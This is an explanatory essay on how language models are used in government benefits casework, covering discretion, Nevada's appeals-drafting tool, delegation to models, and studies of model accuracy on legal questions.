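# Language models and discretionary judgement in government casework

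## What discretion in casework is and how a model comes to exercise it

Public agencies decide very large numbers of claims for unemployment benefit, disability support, housing or asylum. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, point out that American agencies decide more cases each year than all the federal courts combined. The caseworkers who do this work include benefits clerks, asylum decision-makers and the referees who hear appeals. Much of the work is routine, but some of it requires judgement that the law leaves to the official, and over the past few years agencies have started to use language models in that part too. A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to instructions and documents. Nevada has adopted one for unemployment appeals, and the British Home Office has language-model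 tools for asylum files.

Discretion is the room a rule leaves an official to choose between lawful outcomes or to judge how a vague term applies. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart examined it in an essay based on a talk he gave at Harvard in 1956. As Shaw (2013) reconstructs the argument in *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay*, Hart placed discretion between arbitrary choice and applying a determinate rule. An official with discretion has a real choice but must give reasons for it, so a choice made on a whim does not count. Hart also thought that no legal system could do without discretion, because lawmakers cannot foresee every case and do not fully understand their own aims.

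### A worker who quits

Suppose a woman packs orders in a warehouse from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. After three years her employer moves her to a shift from 1 p.m. to 9 p.m. Her four-year-old son's nursery closes at six. Her sister looks after him in the evenings for two weeks but can't continue, so the woman quits and claims unemployment benefit. The law of her (invented) state denies benefit to anyone who leaves work "without good cause" but does not define the phrase. She writes on the claim form that she asked for her old hours back and her supervisor refused. The employer replies that she never asked. The file also includes a text message telling the supervisor that she couldn't keep doing these evenings, which could be a request or just a complaint.

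The caseworker on this file has to decide which facts matter, including whether it counts against her that the sister managed for two weeks. Another nursery across town may stay open later, but that isn't in the file, and he will learn it only if he asks. Magesh and colleagues shadowed the adjudicators who handle such claims in Colorado. They found that a claimant's passing remark about staffing or safety could require a new set of questions, and that many adjudicators kept their own banks of questions in spreadsheets.

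He also has to decide whom to believe. That takes judgement, but it is fact-finding rather than discretion, because the woman either asked for her old hours or did not. He may get the answer wrong, but the law does not leave him free to choose it.

He does have discretion over "good cause". He must decide how pressing a reason has to be, and whether trouble at home counts or only trouble at work. Even after deciding this and believing everything she says, he may find that the claim could go either way, since two weeks is not long to look for other care. A burden of proof settles the matter when the evidence about the facts is evenly balanced, but it doesn't help when the facts are clear and he is unsure how much weight to give them. He can then allow the claim, deny it, send out more questions or pass the file to a senior colleague, and any of these may be lawful.

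Inconsistency is different from discretion. Two caseworkers who reach opposite decisions on the same claim may both have used their discretion soundly and be able to give reasons. A caseworker who allows a claim on Monday, denies an identical one on Friday and can give no reason for the difference is being inconsistent. It is hard to tell these situations apart from outside, because in both, similar cases get different outcomes. Magesh and colleagues use the phrase "benefits roulette" for a system in which the result may depend more on the adjudicator than on the facts.

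### Rules and standards

An income limit on a benefit is a rule, so once the caseworker knows a household's income, he has nothing left to judge. "Good cause" is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when their content is set, which is before people act for a rule and only afterwards for a standard. The woman in the warehouse could not have looked up whether her reason was good enough, because in a sense there was no answer yet.

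All US states require people who quit to have had good cause, according to the U.S. Department of Labor, and many accept only causes connected with the work. Washington State uses both a rule and a standard. Since July 2024, under the Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 1106* (2023), a worker has good cause if her employer permanently moves the start or end of her shift by six hours or more, provided that she has held the shift for 90 days, she did not ask for the change, and seniority does not explain it. The warehouse shift moved by five hours, so she would fall one hour short. She might still qualify under a standard in the same act, which covers a person who had to leave because she could not get care for a child, if she first made "reasonable efforts" to keep the job, such as requesting a different schedule. The rule is easy to apply but excludes some people it was probably meant to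 cover. The standard can include them, but people then have to argue in every case over whether it was met.

Officials interpret such phrases differently, even on similar facts. In January 2022, the Oregon Employment Appeals Board ruled on an assistant restaurant manager who had quit because she worked evenings and her child, who had a severe mood disorder, needed her at home (*Employment Appeals Board Decision 2021-EAB-1061*). The state employment department had denied her benefits, an administrative law judge had reversed the denial, and the board agreed with the judge. She did not meet the specific provision on "compelling family reasons" because she had never asked for time off, even though asking may have been futile. She qualified only under the general definition of good cause, a reason so grave that a sensible person has no reasonable alternative to leaving. The futility might have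 helped her directly in Washington, where the Employment Security Department's *You quit your job* tells claimants to show that they tried to keep the job "unless doing so would be useless".

In a New York case reproduced by FindLaw, the state's appeal board reached the opposite result. A woman resigned on the last day of her maternity leave because she could not find affordable and acceptable childcare, and the board held that she had left without good cause. The reviewing court described good cause as a "factual determination" for the board to make. That label is a little misleading, because how good a reason has to be is not a fact about the claimant.

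### From the counter to the software

The standard account of this power comes from the political scientist Michael Lipsky. Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, wrote about public employees who deal with citizens directly and have wide discretion over benefits or sanctions, among them police officers, teachers, lower-court judges and welfare clerks. He argued that their decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". Piling up rules does not reliably shrink this discretion. Welfare regulations were so voluminous, and changed so often, that workers could enforce them only selectively. (Colorado's code on labour and employment now runs to nearly 400,000 words.)

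Lipsky also explained why reformers could not simply abolish discretion. Some situations are too complicated to reduce to a programmed format, and some call for a response to the particular person, as when a judge weighs the circumstances of one offender. He also argued that discretion props up workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that the worker holds the key to their well-being. But he acknowledged that heavy caseloads push workers into shortcuts and, at worst, into favouritism and stereotyping.

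Two decades later, street-level bureaucrats had largely gone from some Dutch agencies. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how this happened at the office for student grants. Officials there once estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. Computers came in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. By the early 1980s officers only accepted or rejected what the computer proposed, and after a new act in 1986 the computer decided alone unless the student objected. A similar change came to traffic fines in 1990. Under the new system of cameras and fixed sums, a public prosecutor could no longer reduce the fine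 of a driver who showed that a road sign had been missing.

Bovens and Zouridis call the end state a system-level bureaucracy. Its designers hold the remaining discretion, since they must decide what a vague term means before software can apply it. The designers of the grants system built in one reading of the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court rejected that reading. Bovens and Zouridis asked who checks such designers and to whom they answer. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, later added data analysts to the people who hold this discretion, and reported that a computer made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014. They also noted that some caseworkers keep a little hidden discretion by choosing what to type in.

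Automation of this sort suits laws with an if/then structure. It is much harder where the law only lists interests for an official to weigh. To make software apply "good cause", a programmer must first replace it with something countable, such as a six-hour threshold or a points score based on features of the claim. Because the substitute is written down, a court or an auditor can in principle read it, but the claimant may never see it. In Arkansas in 2016, a woman with cerebral palsy lost three of her eight daily hours of state-assisted care, and the only explanation she got was that the nurse's computer had made the decision, as The Star's *Trump's AI push raises red flags for poorest Americans* recounts.

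Two failures from this period still influence the debate, though neither involved a language model. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran at scale from 2016, took a person's yearly income from tax records, averaged it across fortnights and demanded repayment of benefits where the average exceeded the income the person had declared. People with irregular work received debts they did not owe, and in 2019 the government conceded that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt. In 2013, Michigan introduced a system to identify fraudulent unemployment claims. Magesh and colleagues report that it produced false accusations against more than 20,000 claimants, some of whom faced fines as high as $100,000. The Star cites a watchdog report that puts the number at 40,000 people for 2013 to 2015.

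### What a language model does with the file

A language model can process the words "good cause" as written, without replacing them with something that can be counted, so agencies can try it on files that decision trees could not handle. Suppose the agency wants a draft decision on the warehouse claim, meaning a proposed outcome with reasons for an official to sign, change or reject. The process runs roughly as follows.

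1. Someone at the agency or its supplier writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before it sees any case. They cover the format of the draft, its tone, perhaps what to do when the parties disagree. An instruction to begin with whether the claimant tried to keep her job already tilts the draft towards one disputed fact.
2. Search software looks through statutes, guidance and perhaps past decisions for passages that seem relevant, and copies them into the model's input. A great deal hangs on this step. In the Oregon case, a model that received only the provision on family reasons would have had good grounds to draft a denial. The claimant won under the general clause.
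3. The software adds the case documents: her form, the employer's reply, the text message. If a long file goes in as a summary, any fact that the summary omits is lost to the steps that follow.
4. The model generates the draft piece by piece. It computes a probability for every possible next word or part of a word, given all the text so far; the software picks one, adds it, and the cycle repeats. *Judge AI* (2026), by the legal scholar Eric Posner and the researcher Shivam Saran, describes this as predicting the likeliest continuation from patterns in the training text. If legal writing about parents who quit usually goes on to ask whether they looked for other childcare, the draft probably will too.

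The way the software picks each word is one source of variation between runs. Suppose that, where the draft states its outcome, the model gives "denied" a probability of 0.55 and "allowed" 0.45. If the software draws at random in those proportions, about 45 drafts in 100 will allow the claim. If it always takes the most likely word, a setting called temperature zero, all 100 should deny it. In practice, even that setting does not guarantee the same answer twice. In a 2025 experiment cited in *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), Blair-Stanek and Van Durme put hypothetical legal disputes to three models that are now old, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, at temperature zero. They found that some models gave unstable answers to as many as half of the questions.

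Posner and Saran got very different results when they gave a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5, a dispute over which state's law governs a car accident. Klerman and Spamann had earlier put the same dispute to 61 federal judges. In half the versions, a rule required the court to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In the other half, a standard called for the law of whichever state had the "most significant relationship" with the dispute. Relying on precedent, the experimenters took this to be the state where both parties lived. GPT-5 gave the designated answer every time, treating the open phrase in the standard as if it had one settled meaning. The judges gave the designated answer 52% of the time, but Posner and Saran acknowledge that some of them may have been using the discretion the standard gave them. The rule and the standard also differed in content, so the experiment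 cannot isolate the effect of having a standard.

A model has no legal power to exercise discretion, and a caseworker may still sign the decision. But when a model drafts a denial of the warehouse claim, the draft already contains a view of which facts count, whom to believe and how good a reason must be. The designer of a decision tree had to choose that view and write it down, but nobody may have done so for a language model.

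### Who may direct the model

The legislature chose the words "good cause" that govern the warehouse claim. The agency can narrow them by regulation, as Oregon did with its "reasonable and prudent person of normal sensitivity". The caseworker applies them to one file, and appeal bodies and courts correct his errors. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how closely a model's behaviour matches the intentions of those entitled to direct it. In casework, that authority belongs to these public bodies, acting under the law.

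The tool's supplier and the model's developer now also influence the outcome. The supplier sells the tool and may write the system prompt and set up the search. The developer trained the underlying model for customers of every kind and may have no contract with the agency. That training affects how the model interprets a statute and perhaps how readily it accepts an employer's account over an employee's. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) warns that procurement can create power imbalances between agencies and companies.

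Colorado's labour department kept more control over its models than an agency that rents a commercial model can. It hosted them in its own secure computing environment for an experimental tool that suggests follow-up questions, which adjudicators then edit. Magesh and colleagues trained the question-drafting model on 46,000 examples from claims handled by experienced adjudicators, whom the department's managers identified. Managers with the authority to do so thus decided whose sense of a relevant question the tool should imitate. But the base model came from Meta, and a larger Meta model rewrote the old questions to improve their grammar and specificity, though the researchers intended this to leave the content unchanged. Models from Meta, Alibaba and Cohere wrote the instructions paired with those questions for training.

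Agencies have no control over some other choices. Posner and Saran ask whether developers should train models to follow formal law or the law as judges apply it in practice. The warehouse worker's benefit could depend on the answer. If anyone decides this, it is the developer, during training, and the decision applies to every agency that later uses the model.

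## From summary to draft decision: when assistance becomes delegation

How much a developer's choices matter to the warehouse worker depends on what the caseworker does with the model's output. Suppose he receives a draft that denies her claim on the ground that she never asked for her old hours back. He might go back to her text message, decide for himself whether it was a request, and then sign, or he might sign because the draft seems sensible. The file will look the same either way, but he decided the point himself only if he went back to the message.

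Agencies that use language models usually insist that they have delegated nothing, and formally they are right, because an official still holds the power and signs the decision. In practice, though, judgement on a question has moved to the model if the model's output settles the question and the official does not reopen it. Reopening it means going back to the evidence or the law, prepared to reach another answer, rather than just reading the draft closely. By one test, the model made the decision if the official would have signed the opposite draft just as readily, had the model produced it from the same file.

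On this definition, a caseworker can delegate some questions in a case and not others. He may think hard about how pressing a reason has to be and still accept, without checking, the model's answer on whether the applicant asked. A high rate of agreement with the model's drafts doesn't prove that he has stopped judging, since he may have reviewed every question himself and found the drafts sound. Delegation is also sometimes harmless. Judges let clerks draft opinions, and an official doesn't need to recount the days in a filing deadline. Delegation becomes a problem when the law left a choice to a particular official and that official never made it.

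### A scale of uses

Agencies use language models and older kinds of software at several points between receiving a claim and deciding it. These uses can be ranked by how close the output comes to being the final decision.

Search involves the least delegation. The software finds statutes, guidance or old decisions, and the caseworker reads them and draws his own conclusions. But he may unknowingly let the software choose which law he considers, and in the Oregon restaurant manager's case the outcome depended on that choice.

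A caseworker who relies on a model's summary delegates judgements of relevance, because any summary leaves out part of the file. If the summary omits the text message, the warehouse claim becomes one person's word against another's, and nothing in the summary would prompt the caseworker to look further. The British Home Office uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews.

Triage means sorting cases by urgency, need or suspicion before anyone decides them on their merits. It determines who waits and who faces closer scrutiny, and a woman without wages can lose her flat while she waits for a decision. The British Department for Work and Pensions has used a machine-learning classifier, not a language model, on live claims to select which advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, an official should review. The classifier learns from past cases which features went with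 fraud or error, and scores each new claim on that basis. The official decides what to do with the claims it selects, but does not normally see the others.

Flagging marks a particular point in a file as needing attention. Daily Press' *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* describes how Michigan's health department does this with food aid. David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, told state senators in March 2026 that staff could review relatively few cases by hand. The new tool can scan every case before payment and pick those most likely to contain a payment error. Knezek also said that it could target the cases "most likely for fraud". Payment errors are not necessarily fraud, since a household or a clerk can get an income figure wrong innocently.

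A recent federal law gives Michigan a strong reason to have such a tool look for payment errors. States must now pay part of the cost of food aid according to their payment error rate, which does not count people whom the state wrongly turned away. If the department tuned its tool to that rate, it would not be designed to flag wrongful refusals, and staff who conscientiously followed every flag could still miss them all.

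Michigan's case reader may not be a language model. It runs on Vertex AI, a Google platform that hosts generative models and other kinds of machine learning. The department told reporters that it does not use "public-facing" generative AI on cases, which does not rule out a private model. A separate tool that copies figures from pay stubs uses character recognition, an older technique for turning images into text.

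The department also stressed that eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision, an important difference from Michigan's earlier fraud system for unemployment claims. According to an advocacy group cited by Daily Press, the older system treated any discrepancy in the data, however small, as fraud and gave the claimant ten days to respond. The state's auditor general later reviewed 22,000 of its fraud findings and concluded that 93% involved no fraud. Once a flag carries a penalty instead of prompting a person to recheck the file, the system has moved from assisting staff to making decisions.

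A draft decision contains an answer to every question in the case at once, including some that the caseworker might not have thought to ask. He can reopen any of them, but he now has to persuade himself to reject an answer that is already written up.

At the top of the scale, the decision takes effect before anyone looks at the case. The Kansas Department of Labor recently replaced a system that had barely changed in five decades. Machines now handle what PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) calls "auto-adjudication", and workers concentrate on cases that require human judgement. Software can decide cases without a language model, as the Dutch student-grants computer did in the 1980s. But separating the cases that require judgement from the rest is itself a judgement, because a case like the warehouse claim could easily pass for a routine resignation.

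The ranking is only a rough guide to how much judgement an agency actually delegates. An agency that uses a model only for summaries, but whose staff never open the original files, may delegate more than one that has a model draft decisions and whose reviewers examine every draft closely.

### Case notes in a child-welfare agency

One experiment shows where a language model's reading of a case file is reliable and where it starts to replace professional judgement. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, university researchers worked with a large Canadian child-welfare agency that feared it was staying involved with some families for too long. They obtained the records of 720 families. Most families had a service plan listing activities, such as a father learning to control his anger, and caseworkers wrote notes on their calls, visits and emails.

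The researchers drew 100 cases, 25 from each quarter of the range of case lengths. To protect privacy, they used Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta that could run on their own machines. They gave it each note with an activity from the plan, and told it to summarise the note and then answer yes or no to whether the summary showed work on that activity. One researcher read all 6,031 notes and labelled them by hand, asking two colleagues from the agency about the unclear ones.

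The model agreed with the hand labels on 80% of notes in the shortest cases and 73% in the two longest groups. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance), was 0.60 for the shortest cases, 0.40 for those lasting roughly eight months to a year, and 0.47 for the longest. Most disagreements were over notes that the model labelled as showing progress and the researcher did not. In the eight-to-twelve-month group, the model marked 47% of the irrelevant notes as relevant. It was less reliable on the long cases, which the agency had most wanted to understand.

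A stronger model would probably avoid some of these errors, and Llama 3.1 in this size is far behind current models. The researchers had removed names, so the model could not tell which parent a note was about, and it failed to recognise a hospital's acronym as a sign of mental-health treatment. A stronger model would not resolve other disagreements. In one family, the plan was for the agency to engage the separated parents with a mediator. The parents were so often at odds that the caseworker reluctantly did the mediating, which was not really part of the job. The agency's staff could see arguments on both sides about whether this counted as progress on the plan. Management might say it did not, but caseworkers often step outside their duties to build trust with a family.

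A larger model could not supply the right answer to that question, because the agency had not settled on one. This was a research test, not an attempt to build a tool for deployment. But if a supervisor used such labels to decide which cases to close, the model's "yes" or "no" would settle a point on which experienced staff disagree, and the supervisor would see only a count of notes.

The plans also went out of date. A parent who was supposed to spend more time with a child might be placed under house arrest, and the caseworker's notes would then cover custody instead. Software that compared the notes with the old plan could report that work had stalled when the caseworker was dealing with something more urgent.

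### Nevada's appeals tool

Nevada is further up the scale than any of these agencies except Kansas. Its Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) uses a Google system to draft rulings when a worker or an employer appeals a decision on unemployment benefit. DETR and Google began talking in 2023, when the department had a backlog of more than 40,000 appeals left from the pandemic. State officials approved the contract in August 2024. Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* put its value at $1 million. By March 2026 the total price was $2.6 million, of which the state had spent about $1.1 million, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*.

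An appeal starts with a video hearing, at which the parties give evidence before a referee. Software transcribes the recording. A system that Nevada adapted from a Google model takes in the transcript and the documents, and searches a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals. It then drafts a ruling that approves, denies or modifies the claim. If the referee agrees with the draft, he signs and issues it. If he disagrees, he revises the text and DETR investigates the discrepancy.

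*Transforming Public Service* (2025), Nevada DETR's entry for a national award, says the tool frees referees for "nuanced legal interpretation, witness credibility assessment, and ultimate decision-making". A drafted ruling is unlikely to leave those tasks untouched. In a dispute like the warehouse worker's, a ruling must state whether to believe her or her supervisor, or explain why it doesn't matter. The draft therefore contains an assessment of credibility, based on a transcript that doesn't capture the witnesses' tone and manner.

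The contract required that state workers judge 90% of the drafted decisions correct. DETR's side therefore decides what counts as success. Where the law leaves a real choice, "correct" can only mean that the draft chose what those workers would have chosen. A tool that just met the target would produce 1,000 wrong drafts in 10,000 appeals, and referees would have to catch them all. The average can also hide where the mistakes fall. If four appeals in five were simple and the tool got 98% of them right, it could get only 58% of the hard ones right and still reach 90%.

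In DETR's tests on old appeals, the system sometimes referred to the wrong Nevada law, and it did not gather information from all the documents in the file. Christopher Sewell, the department's director, told The Nevada Independent that both problems had been fixed, but that teaching the tool to rule accurately was "taking a lot longer than we thought".

Nevada officials' accounts of the tool's progress are hard to reconcile. In May 2025, Carl Stanfield, DETR's chief information officer, described it as established practice in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*. Around the same time, Timothy Galluzi, the state's chief information officer, told StateScoop in *Nevada is using AI to prescreen unemployment claims* that the department had been using AI on claims for some months with 99.99% accuracy. That is one error in 10,000 cases, a thousandth of the error rate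 the Google contract allows. Yet in March 2026 the appeals tool was still some weeks from release because its accuracy had been disappointing. Galluzi may have meant a different tool, used for first claims rather than appeals, and Stanfield may have been describing a trial as though it were routine.

The award entry has the same weakness. It lists case consistency as "significantly improved" without giving a figure. It credits the Department of Justice with confirming that appeals are now timely, but the Department of Labor oversees state unemployment programmes. The shrinking backlog is also poor evidence of the tool's effect. By September 2024, a month after the state approved the contract, DETR had already reduced the backlog from 40,000 appeals to fewer than 5,000, so the tool cannot have cleared most of them.

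DETR now appears to be using the system on real appeals. Route Fifty's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026) reported in September that it had begun to do so. There appear to be no public figures on how many appeals the tool has handled since then or how often referees have changed its proposed outcome.

The system can process claimants' appeals without their consent. Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant who opposes the project, says in The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster* that claimants cannot opt out and may never learn that the system was used. State senator Dina Neal has objected that the state is contracting away citizens' rights without their knowledge. On August 27, 2026, a legislative committee approved her proposal for a bill on transparency and bias in automated decisions, which the legislature will take up in its 2027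 session. Consent might be worth little if refusing it meant a longer wait for money. Notice would be more useful, because a claimant who knows that a model drafted her ruling can check whether the ruling accounts for all her documents.

### The time arithmetic

DETR's main argument for the tool is speed. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*, Stanfield said in mid-2024 that a referee took three hours on average to review a hearing and write a decision, while the AI took five minutes. The five minutes cover only the draft. In 2026 a spokesperson said that human review could add 10 to 30 minutes, for a total of 15 to 35. Without the tool, a case takes from 10 minutes to several hours.

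| Time without the tool | With a 10-minute review | With a 30-minute review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes slower | 25 minutes slower |
| 15 minutes | no change | 20 minutes slower |
| 30 minutes | 15 minutes saved | 5 minutes slower |
| 1 hour | 45 minutes saved | 25 minutes saved |
| 3 hours | 2 hours 45 minutes saved | 2 hours 25 minutes saved |

The tool takes five minutes to produce a draft, so it saves time only when reviewing the draft is more than five minutes shorter than writing the decision unaided. A referee who could have written a decision in 10 minutes must finish checking the draft in under five, and one who needed 20 minutes has less than 15. The referee need not wait for the draft, so one could leave out the drafting time, but the simplest cases would then take at least as long as they do unaided. For any appeal that takes less than about half an hour unaided,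 the department saves time only if the review is brief.

Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the time savings appear only "if the review is very cursory". That is too strong for long appeals. A referee who needed three hours to write a decision could spend two hours checking a draft and still finish early, because correcting a good draft takes less time than writing one from scratch.

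Her argument regains some force when we consider how the referee spent the three hours. Stanfield's own list includes going back through the transcript, finding the right law and writing the letter. Suppose each takes an hour. A tool that only writes the letter saves the referee at most an hour, and he has delegated very little. To save two hours and 25 minutes, he must also give up most of the rereading and legal research. Roughly, any time the department saves beyond the hour of writing comes from work that the model did and nobody repeated.

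This is clearest in the longest cases. Stanfield said that a hearing can last up to five hours and that a decision with many witnesses and exhibits can take a day. At ordinary speaking speed, five hours of testimony is around 45,000 words, which takes about three hours to read. A referee who reviews such a case in 30 minutes has to rely on memory and notes, or on the draft's account of what the witnesses said.

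The officials' figures imply very different amounts of checking. Route Fifty reported the state's estimate that the tool had made the process four times faster. An appeal that used to take three hours would then take 45 minutes, leaving 40 for review after a five-minute draft. Galluzi's figure was a 30-fold improvement. If it applied to appeals, the same case would take six minutes, leaving the referee one minute for review. In 2025, Stanfield described two minutes for the draft and three to five for the referee to validate it. The spokesperson's estimate a year later was 10 to 30 minutes, which is a less impressive saving but a more plausible amount of time for a review.

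### Does the referee still decide?

"We have to have human review with everything that we do," Sewell said in 2026, and the award entry states that referees keep full authority over every outcome. Nevada can make this case better than most agencies could. As Stanfield pointed out, the referees were at the hearing. They presided over it, heard the witnesses and could question them, so they read the draft with a view of the case already formed and should notice a false account of the testimony. They can reject the draft, and the decision goes out under their name. Claimants also suffer from slow decisions, sometimes badly, and assisted decisions should be compared with those that overworked referees write on their own. Amy Perez, who worked on modernising unemployment systems in Colorado and at the Department of Labor, told Gizmodo that agencies should deploy such tools only once they have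 shown them to be at least as good as a human.

The claim that the referee decides depends on several premises. The one about his authority is sound, since nothing suggests that DETR obliges referees to accept drafts. But rejecting a draft takes more work than accepting it, because the referee must rewrite it and investigate the discrepancy instead of just signing. Driscoll predicts that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts will come to be seen as a bottleneck, though the investigations might equally help DETR find faults in the tool.

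The referee must also know enough to notice a mistake. He usually knows the testimony well enough, at least if the draft reaches him soon after the hearing. Mistakes about documents are harder to catch. If the draft leaves out one exhibit of twenty without flagging the omission, as the tool did in testing, he will notice only if he remembers the exhibit.

The referee is in an even weaker position on the law. Stanfield told Route Fifty that referees would no longer have to research law as intensively, because the AI can find provisions they may never have seen before and they "simply verify" that the right one is there. But a referee can't verify that a provision is the right one without knowing which others might apply, and finding that out is the research he has skipped. Attending the hearing doesn't help with this. The award entry also recommends the tool for training new staff, who are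 the least able to notice when it cites the wrong statute.

He also needs time. Ten to 30 minutes may be ample for a short hearing with one disputed fact, but it is unlikely to be enough to reopen the important questions in a day-long case. The time pressure should have eased now that the pandemic backlog has gone, but DETR bought the tool for its speed and still promotes it on that basis.

Finally, the referee has to use his authority, knowledge and time. Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, gives some reason to doubt that he will. Skip Daly, a state senator, expressed the same worry: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." DETR is in a good position to find out. If it really investigates each disagreement, it must know how many there have been, and it could publish the number alongside the time referees spent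 on each draft. A low number would be ambiguous, since good drafts and careless review both produce one. It would mean more if DETR also had referees decide a sample of appeals before they saw the drafts, and then compared their decisions with the drafts.

Courts can often correct legal errors that a referee misses, but factual errors may be harder to correct. Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court cannot substitute its own judgement for the referee's on questions of fact. If a draft wrongly stated that a claimant never asked for her old hours back and the referee signed it, a court might have to let that finding stand.

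## Which reading of the law the model applies

A court can correct a draft's reading of the law only if the claimant appeals and somebody notices that the draft uses one of several possible readings. Interpretation means working out what a legal text requires before applying it to the facts of a case. The caseworker on the warehouse claim has to interpret "good cause" before he can say whether a nursery that closes at six counts. He can draw on the ordinary meaning of the words, the purpose of the statute, court and tribunal precedents, and the agency's staff guidance.

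### "Good cause" read four ways

Suppose the facts are settled. The text message was only a complaint, so the woman never asked for her old hours back, and nobody knows whether the nursery across town stays open later.

In ordinary English, "good cause" means a good reason, and most people would probably accept that a parent with nobody to look after a four-year-old has a good reason to stop working evenings. On that reading, the caseworker allows the claim.

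The answer is less certain if the caseworker goes by the statute's purpose. Unemployment insurance supports people who lose work through no fault of their own, and her employer moved the shift. But a legislature that denies benefits to people who quit presumably also wants workers to keep their jobs when they can. A caseworker who takes that aim seriously will ask about the other nursery before he decides.

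If the appeal board in the claimant's state has ruled as New York's did on childcare, a caseworker who follows that precedent will deny her benefit. He might decide that the New York reasoning doesn't apply, because the woman in that case was returning from maternity leave, whereas this claimant had her hours changed. If the board has ruled as Oregon's did, she wins only if she had no reasonable alternative, so he still needs to know about the nursery.

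Guidance can add conditions that are not in the statute. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of Colorado's law on pay cuts, which requires that the worker objected to the cut and did not accept the new terms. Suppose the manual in the warehouse worker's state applies the same test to changes of hours. Her complaint may count as an objection, but she then worked the new shift for two weeks, and a caseworker who follows the manual could deny the claim for that reason alone.

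The same facts can therefore lead to an award, a denial or another round of questions. A statute and the binding decisions of higher courts outrank a manual, which only records how the agency understands them. A court can reject that understanding, as the Dutch court did with the travel-expenses rule in the student-grants software. A model's draft may follow any of the four sources, and its stated reasons may not show which one.

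### Law from another state or an earlier year

A model that answers from its training alone draws on text about many jurisdictions, much of it out of date. In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng (2026) measured the effect on answers about Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. Feng asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for three income limits in each of the fifty states and Washington, D.C., a total of 153 questions. Each model answered every question twice, with no documents to consult. Both models gave the right limits for pregnant women and infants 48% to 68% of the time, but were right only 21% to 28% of the time for parents.

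Many of the wrong answers were real limits, but they were out of date or from another state. On 25 questions, GPT gave the same figure both times it was asked, and that figure was another state's current limit. Claude did this on 10 questions. For example, GPT answered the question about infants in New Mexico with New York's limit, 405% of the federal poverty level. Claude more often gave an old figure from the right state, which it did on 22 questions. Because the same number often matches both another state's current limit and an old limit from the right state, Feng attributed an answer to another state only after ruling out the right state's earlier figures.

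Feng ran both models with little or no reasoning, so the test measured recall, and an agency would normally supply the relevant law. Still, a legal rule taken from the wrong state is harder to catch than an income limit, which an official can check against a table. A draft might deny the warehouse claim because only causes connected with the work count. That is the law in many states, though perhaps not in this one, so the sentence would look correct.

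Older models did not always apply the right law even when it was supplied. In Posner and Saran's car-accident experiment, each model received the governing law along with the facts. GPT-4.1 still always chose the state where both parties lived, so all its answers were right under the standard and wrong under the rule. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not make this mistake.

### What the search brings in

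Agencies usually rely on search software to supply the law, and its quality varies a great deal. The U.S. Department of Labor publishes an annual comparison of state unemployment laws that takes its lawyers more than six months to prepare. Emaan Hariri and Daniel Ho turned this comparison into a test of yes-or-no questions about whether a given state has a given provision. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) put 1,647 such questions to three more tools. Two commercial products, Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI, answered 58% and 64% correctly, when answering yes to everything would have scored 50%. A research tool called STARA, which keeps each provision together with its definitions and cross-references, reached 83%.

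Some errors came from missing the relevant provision and others from misreading it. Westlaw's tool, for example, answered that Alaska may deduct overpaid food aid from unemployment benefit and cited unrelated sections. The systems also confused closely related legal concepts and misinterpreted exceptions.

The official survey was also incomplete. STARA found programmes or authorising laws for self-employment assistance in five states that the department's lawyers had missed, and correcting such gaps raised its score to 92%. The comparison slightly favours STARA, because some of the researchers had helped to build it and they focused the corrections on its answers. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per query, so they had to cut the context. An agency that searches only its own state's law has an easier task, but Nevada's tool still cited the wrong provisions in testing.

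A further problem arises when the search returns a manual alongside the statute. In an experiment on Colorado law by Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, all the systems received statutes, regulations and the labour department's internal guide, and the basic prompt told them simply to "use the provided document". That instruction does not distinguish conditions the legislature imposed from considerations officials thought helpful. The researchers' own, more elaborate method does, because in its first step the model sorts what it finds into statutory requirements, considerations from the guide and principles from case law, with a note that not every consideration applies to every case.

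Researchers can blur the same distinction when they build tools to check decisions. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes a system that checks whether food-aid decisions in California are legal. The system takes its model of the law from a state manual that turns federal and state requirements into detailed rules. That is reasonable where the manual's rules have legal force. But the system can detect only departures from the manual, so decisions that follow the manual will pass even if it misreads the statute.

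### A change of instructions

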